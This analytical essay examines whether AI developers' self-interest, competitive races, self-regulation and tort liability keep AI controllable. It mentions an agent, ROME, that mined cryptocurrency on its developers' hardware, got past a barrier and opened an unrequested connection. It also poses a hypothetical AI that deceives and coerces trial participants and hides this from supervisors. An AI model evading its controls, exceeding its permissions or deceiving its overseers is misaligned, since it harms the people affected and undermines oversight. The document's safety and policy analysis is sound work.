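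Leaders accept some of this danger because loose supervision would be worse for them. According to Boing Boing's (2013) summary of Shapiro's explanation, the people who volunteer for such groups tend to be passionate and undisciplined, and without close supervision they overspend and carry out overlapping, self-defeating attacks. So leaders record who gets paid and what each person is planning, even though the capture of a leader can then bring down the whole organisation.

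Better recruits wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Even a loyal follower may not know which attacks would help the cause and which would discredit it. The leader can explain, but the authorities might intercept each message. Disloyal followers are even harder to manage, because punishing them gives them a reason to become informers.

A 2005 letter illustrates leaders' fear of losing popular support. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, had no objection to killing Americans, but he wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led its branch in Iraq, to question his attacks on Shia Muslims and his videos of beheadings.

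Of the four histories, this one best supports the self-interest argument. These leaders are malicious and mostly operate in secret, yet they risk their own safety to gain control. That control makes the violence serve their aims, which may mean fewer deaths in one place and more in another.

Shapiro's evidence favours groups that kept written records, because armies can't capture documents from groups that wrote nothing down. His sources may therefore exaggerate how much control the average leader establishes. His conclusion about secrecy is still fairly reassuring. According to Social Science Space (2015), he thinks secrecy normally prevents terrorist organisations from operating effectively, and he treats al-Qaeda before the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an exception because it had a secure base in Afghanistan.

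### What they paid for, and how AI differs

| Case | Who bore the cost of lost control? | Could the actor see the danger? | When did control come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear weapons | Potentially everyone, including the leaders | Partly; secrecy misled even presidents | Before any unauthorised use, but about 15 years late for Minuteman |
| Soviet biological weapons | Mostly residents near the plant | Yes, but residents could not | Partly after the accident, by moving the work |
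| Stuxnet | Owners of infected computers, and the makers, who lost secrecy | Apparently | Before release, though it still spread |
| NotPetya | Mostly businesses and public bodies, in Ukraine and abroad | Probably | No effective limits |
| Armed groups | Leaders, followers and victims | Usually, through reports from followers | Before and after costly mistakes |

The actors in these cases were most willing to adopt controls that stopped their own subordinates from acting without permission. They protected strangers mainly when harming them would have backfired, for example by exposing Stuxnet or making al-Qaeda less popular. This fits the self-interest argument, but the Minuteman history is worse than that argument would suggest. Losing control of a missile could have started a war that killed the people responsible for the lock, and they still put readiness first.

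The sample is also skewed, because historians can study only the secret programmes that came to light, often through accidents or defectors. Careful programmes may have stayed secret.

Training an AI to follow directions also makes it a better product, unlike adding a lock to a nuclear weapon, which doesn't make the weapon more powerful. This gives a selfish developer an extra reason to make its AI controllable, but it makes it harder for rivals to help each other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites Cold War cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links as a precedent for helping a competitor be safer out of self-interest. It also warns that technical help with safety might advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that topics such as incident reporting may be safer.

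Unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI can also look for a way around its controls. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency on its developers' processors, got past a barrier they were relying on. In this respect an AI is more like the followers Shapiro describes than like a missile, and its owner may need to supervise it continuously instead of fitting a lock once.

AI developers get more practice at controlling their technology than the owners of nuclear weapons. People use AI systems every day, so developers can learn from frequent small failures, though they learn little about rare disasters this way. No government has had that sort of experience with unauthorised nuclear launches.

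Copying makes control harder to keep. NotPetya's makers used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (Columbia SIPA, 2022). The agency had strong reasons to keep the tool to itself, but when it failed to do so, other people suffered most of the damage. A stolen AI model could cause the same problem. Even if its developer had spent heavily on control, the thief could alter the copy and would decide how to use it.

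A controllable AI could also weaken Shapiro's dilemma for a hostile leader. It would need no wages and have no reason to inform on its owner to the police, so the leader could supervise it with fewer witnesses. It would still leave traces, such as computing bills and stored records. But if AI could replace some followers, the leader would have a stronger reason to invest in an obedient system, and everyone else would lose some of the protection that disobedient followers now provide.

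## Does competition undo a developer's reasons to be careful?

A developer that wants a controllable AI may still rush, because testing takes time and a rival could finish first. This can become a race to the bottom, in which companies each cut safety to keep up with the others and all end up taking more risk than any of them wanted, without any getting ahead.

Drug companies also profit from being early, but they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures, which limits how far safety can fall. These limits are weaker for AI developers, and weakest for developers nobody can identify.

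### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far safety would fall in a simple race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

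A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either of them is. Both begin at s = 0.8, which means a 20% chance of disaster. One team considers dropping to 0.79:

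- Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008.
- It already had a 50% chance of winning, and its AI would now be 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. That costs it 0.005.

The gain exceeds the loss, so the team and its rival both cut their safety levels. They continue until the gain has shrunk to 0.005, equal to the loss, at s = 0.5. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.4 to 0.25. It would have been 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety.

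With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as teams or enmity are added. It rises with µ, because shortcuts are worth less when capability matters more. With µ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
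| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities increases the risk of disaster. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take shortcuts than one that thinks it might be strong. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team sets its safety level just low enough to keep the runner-up from competing, so the smaller its lead, the more safety it gives up. At e = 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2, or an 80% chance of disaster.

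More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then likely to be strong enough not to need shortcuts.

A hidden team affects the others' choices only if they suspect it exists. Two teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose s = 0.5 at e = 1. If both come to believe there is a third team, they choose s = 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, even if the third team doesn't exist.

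Armstrong and his co-authors leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Extending their formula to an enmity of 2 gives a 75% chance of disaster with two teams. They also leave out what a successful winner does to everybody else, so the model covers whether systems are controllable, not whether they are harmless.

Nobody knows what value of µ would describe real AI development, so the percentages only show the direction of each factor's effect. Real races also involve more than one choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game of at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each additional round, and varied how much private risk the players could face. As its title indicates, unsafe choices depended on a player's position in the race.

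### When rivals can see each other stop

Later models qualify the result about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that when states learn about each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies a different kind of information, whether a rival has stopped. Two firms improve their technology at the same speed, and either can stop for good at any time. Each improvement risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but using existing technology is safe. A firm earns more when it is ahead of its rival, but eventually another improvement isn't worth the risk, even to a firm whose rival has stopped.

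If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past the point where taking the lead is no longer worth the danger. Suppose firm A stops there. Firm B could take the lead by continuing, but the danger is too great, so B stops too. A can predict this, so it isn't afraid to stop first. Competition may still take the firms further than a monopolist would have gone.

This arrangement can fail if B is slow to notice that A has stopped. In the meantime, B keeps improving, so A loses business and the risk of disaster remains. If the delay is long enough, the firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither can do better by stopping alone.

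Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. Their numerical example is illustrative, not an estimate for AI. At one speed of detection, the firms can't agree to stop together unless each gives the other at least a 9% chance of being rational. Once that chance exceeds about 17%, always racing to disaster is no longer an equilibrium. These thresholds are low because the technology in the example is very dangerous. With a less dangerous technology, racing would harm the firms less, so each would need to be more confident that its rival is rational before agreeing to stop.

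Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival will respond sooner, but it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In the same example, increasing the detection rate by 60% lowers the 17% threshold to about 13% but raises the 9% threshold to about 11%.

A secret developer could see a public company stop, but the company couldn't see whether the secret developer had stopped too. The company would therefore have to stop first and trust a rival it knows nothing about to do the same. If the rival is the type that never stops, disaster is certain in this model whatever the company does.

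Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger makes firms stop earlier when they can see each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players will race however large the catastrophe is. A developer can't escape the disaster by waiting if it expects its rival to launch an equally dangerous system soon. Whether greater danger makes developers more careful therefore depends largely on whether one developer's restraint leads the others to hold back too.

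### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and her co-authors use a simpler game to identify what would help. Two companies each choose whether to cooperate, by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, or to defect. If a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here *a* is the company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* if only it cooperates, *c* if only it defects, and *d* if both defect. Each of the five conditions changes one of these payoffs in a way that makes cooperating more attractive.

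| Condition | What it means | If one competitor is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p is high | Mostly fails, because nobody can check the competitor's intentions or record |
| Shared upside | a is high | Survives in part, but the others can't offer the competitor a share of any reward |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | Survives if the known companies are well ahead |
| Low advantage | c is low | Mostly fails, because customers and courts can't punish the competitor |
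| Shared downside | d is low | Survives if the competitor also fears a disaster |

In an invented example, let a = 10, b = 0, c = 7 and d = 4. A company should then cooperate if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. If c were 11, exploiting a careful rival would be more rewarding than cooperating with it, and the company should not cooperate even if it were certain its rival would.

Now suppose that two known companies each think the other is 90% likely to cooperate, but suspect there is a hidden third developer that would certainly defect, and that one defector does as much damage to the arrangement as two. If they think there is a 30% chance that the hidden developer exists, each sees a 63% chance (0.9 × 0.7) that everyone else will cooperate, which is just enough for them to cooperate. If they think there is a 40% chance that it exists, that figure falls to 54%, and the two companies stop cooperating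 with each other.

This example probably makes a hidden developer look too powerful. A developer that is years behind can't take much business from the leaders, so they could ignore it for a while. Low exposure is also the condition known companies can most easily judge for themselves, though they may overestimate their lead over a developer they can't see.

Shared downside, where the developer would be harmed along with everyone else, is the only other condition that could restrain the hidden developer itself without anyone finding that developer. It doesn't apply to deliberate attacks on other people, or to a developer that doesn't care about its own survival.

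### Promises to slow down

The heads of some leading AI companies say they would prefer to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. These statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are only weak evidence of what it would do.

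Anthropic once went further by promising to pause development regardless of what competitors did. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous models, and Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the rewritten policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

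The rewritten policy leaves room for a pause when exposure, in Askell's terms, is low. That is understandable for a company that thinks a less careful rival would take its place. But Armstrong's model predicts that the leader will cut safety most in a close race, so the exception applies when a binding promise would be most useful.

The company still accepts some delays, but Mowshowitz's reading of its October prospectus suggests that it hasn't restored the promise.

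Amodei returned to the subject on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

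Evaluators could help companies verify that a rival had slowed down, which matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a company can let evaluators in and still continue at full speed.

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, sets out what it asks of each company:

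- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't require companies to publish the audits, and it puts no limit on how fast they develop AI. According to the text, it might make sense to turn the four measures into law over time, but each company would still be free to choose its own speed.

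Gan's paper, dated November 2026, still describes the accord as voluntary. It also calls the accord the latest industry response, so developers had apparently not adopted a common limit on speed, the demanding part of Amodei's proposal. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra that month didn't break the accord, which sets no rules about release dates.

Gan estimates how much a limit on speed would matter by modeling three companies in the period between an AI that automates programming for machine learning and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Being early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

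| Policy | Share of computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| All three raise safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power | 75% | 54% |
| One company slows almost to a stop | 35% at each rival | 57% |
| A common limit delays all three by up to 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common limit with no maximum delay | 0.06% | 6% |

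The company that slows down alone achieves only 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three companies. More safety spending helps, but the companies offset some of the benefit by racing faster.

The exact figures deserve little confidence. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the model would produce the racing speed assumed at the start. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, a common limit reduces it to about 4%. Companies in the model also earn nothing from serving customers, so they readily switch computing power from customers to research. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably offset less of the extra safety spending.

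Gan finds that, in theory, the race would also end if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. No company could then get ahead, and each would choose the same pace as under a common limit. But hidden developers could use the publications too, so ending the race this way would create another danger.

A real limit on speed would also face legal problems, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. Even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, as Gan notes, and hidden developers would not attend them.

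### Two industries that policed themselves

American nuclear operators have policed themselves much better than American chemical companies have. Both industries began policing themselves after a disaster at one company damaged the reputation of the rest.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. It sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant and give it a grade. The chief executives of the other companies see the grades, though the public doesn't, so a bad grade is embarrassing.

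Each company had a selfish reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant. The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes this motive. Trout sees a similar problem in AI, where an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation.

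Embarrassment wasn't always enough. The institute criticised the managers of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that corporate management was to blame, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

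The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme followed the gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984. The main American trade association adopted the programme in 1988 and required members to commit to codes of safe and clean practice. But for years members didn't have to let outsiders check their compliance, and the association had no serious penalty for those that ignored the codes.

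In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care improved their environmental performance faster than other chemical companies. They took the emissions that plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each substance by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its part of the industry. Members didn't improve faster, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

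Companies that pollute heavily may have been more likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members would be unfair. King and Lenox partly avoid this problem by looking at improvement over time, but companies that joined may still have differed from those that didn't in unrecorded ways.

The programme looks less useless in later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, who found that its members' plants polluted more than similar plants but had fewer accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its staff, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. So the programme may have worked mainly where members already had a selfish reason to improve.

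Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear institute was more successful because it had an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. It also helped that there were only a few dozen nuclear companies, that their plants had much in common, and that nobody could run a commercial reactor without a licence. In the institute's early years, most of the companies were also local monopolies, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor.

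Competition came later, when utilities sold about half of American reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't. It found that safety did not deteriorate, although some people had expected the new owners to neglect it, and that it improved on some measures. A likely reason is that a reactor earns money only while it is running, and safety problems can shut it down for months.

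This is good evidence that competition doesn't always make companies careless. It makes them careless when taking care loses them sales or time, as it did when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. A reactor owner, by contrast, could make more money by avoiding failures that would interrupt its business.

The White House accord gives AI companies outside inspections, as the nuclear institute did, but no agency that can shut down a company with bad results. The signatories also have less control over their shared reputation than nuclear operators had, because an uninspected, pseudonymous developer could cause an accident that turned the public against all of them.

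## Does liability reach a developer who cannot pay or cannot be found?

No agency enforces the White House accord, but anyone injured by an AI system can sue its developer under tort law. Tort law covers most wrongs that people can sue over, such as car crashes and defective products, but not broken contracts. A company that expects to pay for harm to strangers has a financial reason to prevent it.

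In the example at the start, a safety measure was worth $0.8bn to its developer and $40.8bn to everyone combined. If courts could make the developer pay for everyone's losses, the measure would be worth $40.8bn to the developer too. The developer could also choose how to prevent the harm, which is useful when regulators know less about the technology than it does.

Lawsuits change the behavior of companies that can be found and can pay. According to Econlib, victims or their families sued American makers of private aircraft after 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of them, and by the 1990s the industry had almost stopped production. Output began to recover only after 1994, when Congress limited suits over planes more than 18 years old. But accident rates had already been falling steadily, so this is better evidence that liability makes companies cut back than that it makes them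 more careful.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under the law of negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that courts interpret reasonable care narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth making or a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, a court would be unlikely to ask whether a developer should have built its AI at all. The victim would have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe.

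Under strict liability, the developer must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil wants them to also apply it to training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals. He considers this a modest legal change, but he doesn't expect courts to make it unless somebody persuades them that AI is abnormally dangerous.

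Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for precautions that nobody has discovered yet. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) uses this as a central argument for strict liability, because negligence means neglecting established practices, and AI has few of them.

Product liability is a third route. A victim who blames a product's design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is close to proving negligence, even though lawyers often call product liability strict. The rules also apply only to commercial sellers, so they would not cover a developer that used an AI solely for its own purposes.

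Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that developers create for other people, but he would make negligence easier to prove. Under his proposal, if a model behaved much like a person committing a crime, the victim could go before a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

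Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own systems. If a developer never tests for a danger, a victim's lawyer has no test results to use against it. This is a serious problem because society relies heavily on developers to discover these dangers. He concludes that government inspectors or neutral experts need to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

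### The judgment-proof problem

Both rules assume that the developer will pay. Its expected payment, if its AI causes harm, is

p × min(D, A)

where D is the damage, A is the value of the assets that a court can reach, and p is the chance that victims identify the developer and make it pay. The expression min(D, A) means the smaller of D and A.

Suppose an AI does $100bn of damage and its developer has $2bn of reachable assets. If the probability p that the developer has to pay is 0.5, it expects to pay $1bn. If it hides well enough to reduce p to 0.01, it expects to pay $20m, or 0.02% of the damage. The table also includes a richer company and a hobbyist who works under a pseudonym.

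| Developer | p | A | Expected payment for $1bn of damage | For $100bn | For $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, rich company | 0.5 | $200bn | $500m | $50bn | $100bn |
| Known, smaller company | 0.5 | $2bn | $500m | $1bn | $1bn |
| Hidden company | 0.01 | $2bn | $10m | $20m | $20m |
| Pseudonymous hobbyist | 0.01 | $50,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

The smaller company expects to pay the same amount for a $1,000bn disaster as for a $100bn one, so it has "no further reason to care" whether the harm is larger, as Weil writes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*.

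The part of the formula about assets comes from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell shows that having few assets can lead a person to take too little care, and also to take up a dangerous activity that a richer person would avoid. In his example, an electricity company with $100m builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

Shavell finds that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful defendant then owes nothing. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $100bn accident from 2% to 1%, and the developer has $2bn and is certain to be caught. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer 1% of $2bn, or $20m. Under negligence, it saves the full 2% of $2bn, or $40m, provided courts accept the precaution as reasonable care. If the precaution cost $30m, the developer would take it under negligence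 but not under strict liability.

That advantage may not hold when care costs money. Shavell's model treats care as effort, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when care is a monetary expense. Both rules give the developer far too little incentive, since the precaution is worth $1bn to the victims. If the developer has only a 1% chance of being caught, its savings fall to $200,000 and $400,000 under the two rules.

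In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed separating the problem of defendants who disappear from that of defendants who can't pay, which economists had often treated as the same. The distinction matters because larger awards can make up for a low chance of being caught, but only if the defendant has the money. If a developer with $2bn has a 1% chance of being caught after doing $10m of damage, a court could restore its incentive to take care by awarding 100 times the damage, or $1bn. After $100m of damage, the award would have to be $10bn, which the developer doesn't have.

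Prison can deter people who have little money to lose, as Shavell notes, but only if the authorities can find them.

### Keeping assets out of reach

A company can also reduce A deliberately. If a parent company with $50bn runs a dangerous project itself, and has a 50% chance of owing $100bn for an accident, it expects to pay $25bn. If it moves the project to a subsidiary with $2bn, and courts respect the separation, the expected payment falls to $1bn even though the project is no safer.

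*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examined whether companies try to avoid liability in industries that expose workers to serious risks. Some occupational diseases appear many years after exposure, so a company has time to prepare before anyone sues. For example, it can leave the hazardous stage of production to a separate small company, which may have few assets or no longer exist when the claims arrive.

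Ringleb and Wiggins statistically analyzed the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, a period that included an expansion of liability in the early 1970s. They linked this expansion to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that avoidance of liability might be a significant problem.

The arrival of small firms is only indirect evidence that companies were dodging liability. Some may have been genuine newcomers, attracted by the higher prices larger competitors charged to cover legal costs. But the pattern of American chemical spills also hints at dodging. In states with strict liability, small firms seem to have caused a disproportionate number of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills, though strict liability made no clear difference to spills of some other chemicals, such as halogenated solvents.

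This sort of avoidance could be easier for an AI developer than for a manufacturer, because a developer can copy a model to a new company much faster than a manufacturer can move a factory, and the new company can rent its computers instead of owning them. But many AI accidents would cause harm within days, so the developer would have less time to move its money than an employer whose workers fall ill 20 years later.

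Courts can sometimes make a parent company pay what its subsidiary owes (called piercing the corporate veil), but only if they know who the parent is. Governments can also require anyone who undertakes a dangerous activity to have a minimum amount of money, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may exclude people who should be allowed to take part. In an earlier article, he imagined a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage but whose expected damage was only about $100,000. A careful owner might be willing to pay the $100,000 but not have millions in the bank. Compulsory insurance, the subject of the next section, can let such an owner take part.

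### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes awarding punitive damages for near misses, so that developers who could not pay for a catastrophe pay for the risk of one before it happens.

He imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total. A jury also finds that deploying the AI created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1,000bn. That risk has an expected cost of $2bn, so each participant receives $20m in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

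Punitive damages across many near misses should add up to the cost of the catastrophes that the developers risked. If courts expect 200 near misses for each $1,000bn catastrophe, they must award $5bn for each near miss, which a developer with $2bn can't pay either.

The proposal would still make this developer much more careful. Suppose its AI has a 0.01% chance each year of causing the catastrophe, and therefore about a 2% chance of a near miss. Under ordinary strict liability, even a developer that is certain to be caught expects to pay 0.01% of $2bn, or $200,000 a year. With Weil's damages, it expects to lose 2% of $2bn, or $40m a year. That is about 200 times as much, though still less than half of the $100m a year that the risk costs everyone else. For a hidden developer with a 1% chance of being caught, the expected loss under Weil's damages falls to $400,000 a year.

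Weil gives a fuller formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A victim's punitive damages would be

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. C<sub>P</sub> is the victim's own compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm the developer could pay for. E<sub>P</sub> measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is connected with the catastrophe, and E<sub>A</sub> is its average across all such injuries. For example, if precautions that halve the victim's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2.

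In the clinical trial, N is $2bn, each participant has a 1/100 share of the compensation, and all the injuries are equally connected with the catastrophe, so the formula gives $20m for each participant.

### Would near-miss damages work?

The proposal depends on near misses happening. A capable AI might behave well until it could do enormous damage, or an accident might escalate too quickly for anyone to sue. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also doubts that courts could easily find smaller harms that reliably correlate with catastrophic ones. Weil acknowledges this limit but sees no strong reason to think that near misses will be rare. He adds that developers only have to expect them, since the prospect of paying might make developers careful enough that no case ever arises.

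That reply works best if the rule exists before the dangerous systems do. Courts can't announce a rule before a case reaches them, and cases take years, so Weil prefers that legislatures act first.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents without preventing the catastrophe. Weil designed his formula to account for this. If a developer halves its expected near misses from 200 to 100 but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the damages for each near miss double from $5bn to $10bn, so its total expected damages stay the same. But a developer that eliminates near misses altogether would avoid these damages, because nobody would have a case to bring.

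This safeguard works only for developers that can pay the full award. The developer with $2bn loses $2bn in a near miss whether the award is $5bn or $10bn. If it halves its near misses, its expected loss falls from $40m to $20m a year, even though its AI is as likely as before to cause a catastrophe. A developer that cannot pay the full award therefore has the strongest incentive to hide the warning signs.

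Trout also objects that courts' estimates of catastrophic risk would be improvised and vary widely, so a developer might protect itself better by spending on lawyers than on safety. Weil responds that any AI policy has to assume some level of risk, and that a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. The jury would have to estimate the risk a reasonable developer would have seen before the accident. He thinks errors matter little as long as juries aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

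Unbiased errors in jury awards don't cancel out, however, for a developer with limited assets. Suppose the correct award is $1.5bn, and juries are equally likely to award $0.5bn or $2.5bn. A developer who can pay either award in full expects to pay $1.5bn on average, but one with only $2bn pays either $0.5bn or $2bn, an average of $1.25bn.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula, partly to limit juries' discretion. It would increase damages with the number of items an incident matched on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the list arbitrary and thinks that deciding whether an incident matched an item would still take a lot of judgement. Weil's formula is closer to the harm that matters, but its terms are much harder to measure.

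American law is another obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. The constitutional guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation. Weil replies that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone wouldn't, which doesn't require malice, and that a statute would give developers the fair warning required for due process.

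He told AXRP that courts were unlikely to make this change, and that legislatures almost always restrict liability when they change the law. He hopes that politicians who become frightened enough to consider banning advanced AI will see liability as a mild alternative.

### Foreign, governmental and pseudonymous developers

Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments against developers whose assets are abroad. He concedes that such a treaty may not be feasible, and that without one, a country with strict rules might drive developers abroad.

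A foreign company that sells its AI to Americans is easier to reach than one that doesn't, because American courts can seize money that its customers owe it. But a foreign developer that gives its model away has no such income for courts to seize.

Even when a government allows people to sue it, taxpayers pay the damages, so the officials who took the risk may lose nothing. AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked about a case in which the military accidentally drops a nuclear bomb on a farmer's field, and the bomb doesn't explode even though five of its six safeguards are off. Under a rule like Weil's, the farmer might claim damages for the explosion that nearly happened as well as for the crops. Weil doubted that having to pay would make the military much more careful. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would therefore lose most of its influence over them.

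Several parties may share responsibility for harm caused by an open-weight model. Suppose one company trains a model, someone else modifies it, and a third party sells the result. Weil thinks the victim could sue all three. In most American states, he says, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the liable parties, which can then seek contributions from the others. Some states instead limit each party to its own share.

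A victim who can't find the person who modified the model might still get money from the company that trained it. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its Llama 4 model to build a biological weapon. That possible liability gives Meta a reason to be careful about what it releases, but the person who modified the model still expects to pay the hobbyist's $500.

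Liability also doesn't cover harm that a developer causes indirectly through competition. Suppose Chinese developers learn from Meta's Llama 4 and catch up with OpenAI, which then rushes to release a system that injures somebody. Weil doesn't think a court could plausibly hold Meta responsible, even if OpenAI would have been more careful without the pressure.

### The laws in force and the proposals

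Since 1 January 2026, a California law, Assembly Bill 316, has barred people who develop, modify or use an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The agent ROME, for example, opened a connection that nobody had asked for. If such an agent injured a Californian, its developers couldn't escape liability merely by saying that it had acted on its own.

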